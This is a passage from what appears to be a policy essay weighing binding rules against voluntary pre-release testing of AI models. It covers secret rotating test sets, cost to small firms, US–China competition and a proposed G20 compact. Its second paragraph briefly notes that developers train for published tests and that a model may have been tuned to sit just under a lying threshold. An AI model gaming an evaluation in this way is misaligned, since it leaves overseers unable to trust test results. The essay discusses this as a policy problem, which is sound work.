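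Officials can reduce the problem by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. Given 100 new requests, the model in the example would refuse about 70 and fail. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that tests models on data it keeps from them. Keeping tests secret and replacing them is harder for long hacking tasks, which are expensive to build and may leak to a developer if the test runs on the developer's computers.

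Voluntary limits also give companies a reason to aim for a score, as xAI may have done to get a later model just under its limit on lying. But if every developer trains for the same test, its blind spots affect every model, which is a danger that separate tests do not have. For a related reason, Christoph favors a common reporting format, which would let evaluators keep using different methods and find risks that a single method might miss.

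### 5. Strict national rules hand the lead to rivals abroad

President Trump has signed orders to remove regulatory barriers to AI and has presented it as central to American competitiveness, but his administration supports voluntary testing. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

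In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The same concern for national advantage affects work on standards. In a statement about the international network, NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement.

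A rule sets a developer back further in this competition if it delays development than if it delays only releases. Suppose that an American developer is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, and that each produces a new model every four months. If a compulsory test delays every American release by a month but work on the next model continues, the lead falls to five months and stays there. If all development must stop during the test, each American model takes five months, so the developer loses a month of its lead with every model and has none left after six models.

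Testing a model before release need not stop development. Under the June executive order, the US government asks for up to 30 days with a finished model, and developers can keep working on the next one. The government also has the model during the delay, because it receives it for testing. The developer does lose sales, which help pay for later models.

Foreign rivals also face rules. The EU applies its AI Act to Chinese companies that sell there, and China requires its own assessment before a chatbot launches publicly.

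American law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If such a model were as capable as the best American ones, strict American rules would slow careful developers without removing the danger. For now, the most capable models are American, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell well short of the strongest models in AISI and CAISI's hacking tests. American rules would therefore apply to the most dangerous models first, but that advantage would shrink as foreign developers caught up.

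An international agreement could address the competition directly. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

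The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reassure each that the other was accepting similar limits. But the group works by consensus, and the American position makes binding rules unlikely. An agreement on principles could also let each country choose its own tests. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. A government that blocked an agreement could therefore delay the British bill as well.

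Countries could lower the cost of national rules without a treaty by accepting one another's test reports. Christoph expects companies to use the EU's format worldwide if that costs less than preparing a separate report for each regulator. Accepting foreign reports should appeal most to countries that import AI, while those that want to build their own may prefer domestic rules that help local testers develop.

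### Reasons to wait and reasons never to act

Some of these arguments depend on circumstances that could change. Immature tests are a reason to delay compulsory thresholds only until independent testers usually reach the same verdict and their results predict what a model can do outside the test. The braking case supports starting with a pledge and adding a law later. Foreign competition is a reason to wait only while rivals face weaker rules and can catch up.

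People can keep arguing for delay indefinitely unless someone decides in advance what would end it. NHTSA gave carmakers more than five years to meet its braking rule and now proposes two more years because the technology has progressed less than the agency expected. A legislature could limit this risk by requiring common reporting now and setting a date to review whether the tests are good enough to use for thresholds.

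Even with excellent tests, small firms would still find a fixed cost harder to bear than large firms would, and companies would still gain by training for a published test. These are permanent reasons to avoid certain designs, such as a fixed list of public questions that each developer pays to run. But a shared fund for testing and secret, changing tests would reduce both problems, so neither is a good reason to reject every binding standard.

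Self-restraint would make a law unnecessary only if every capable developer practiced it, even when a release would be profitable and the harm would fall on others. Developers have not yet shown that they all do this.

The most lasting objection is that officials could abuse a power to block models, for example to punish a company that had quarreled with the government. Better tests would not remove that danger, but Cato warns that the voluntary accord carries it too. Anyone who distrusts officials therefore has reason to oppose a broad licensing power, but also to prefer a narrow statute to an informal arrangement.
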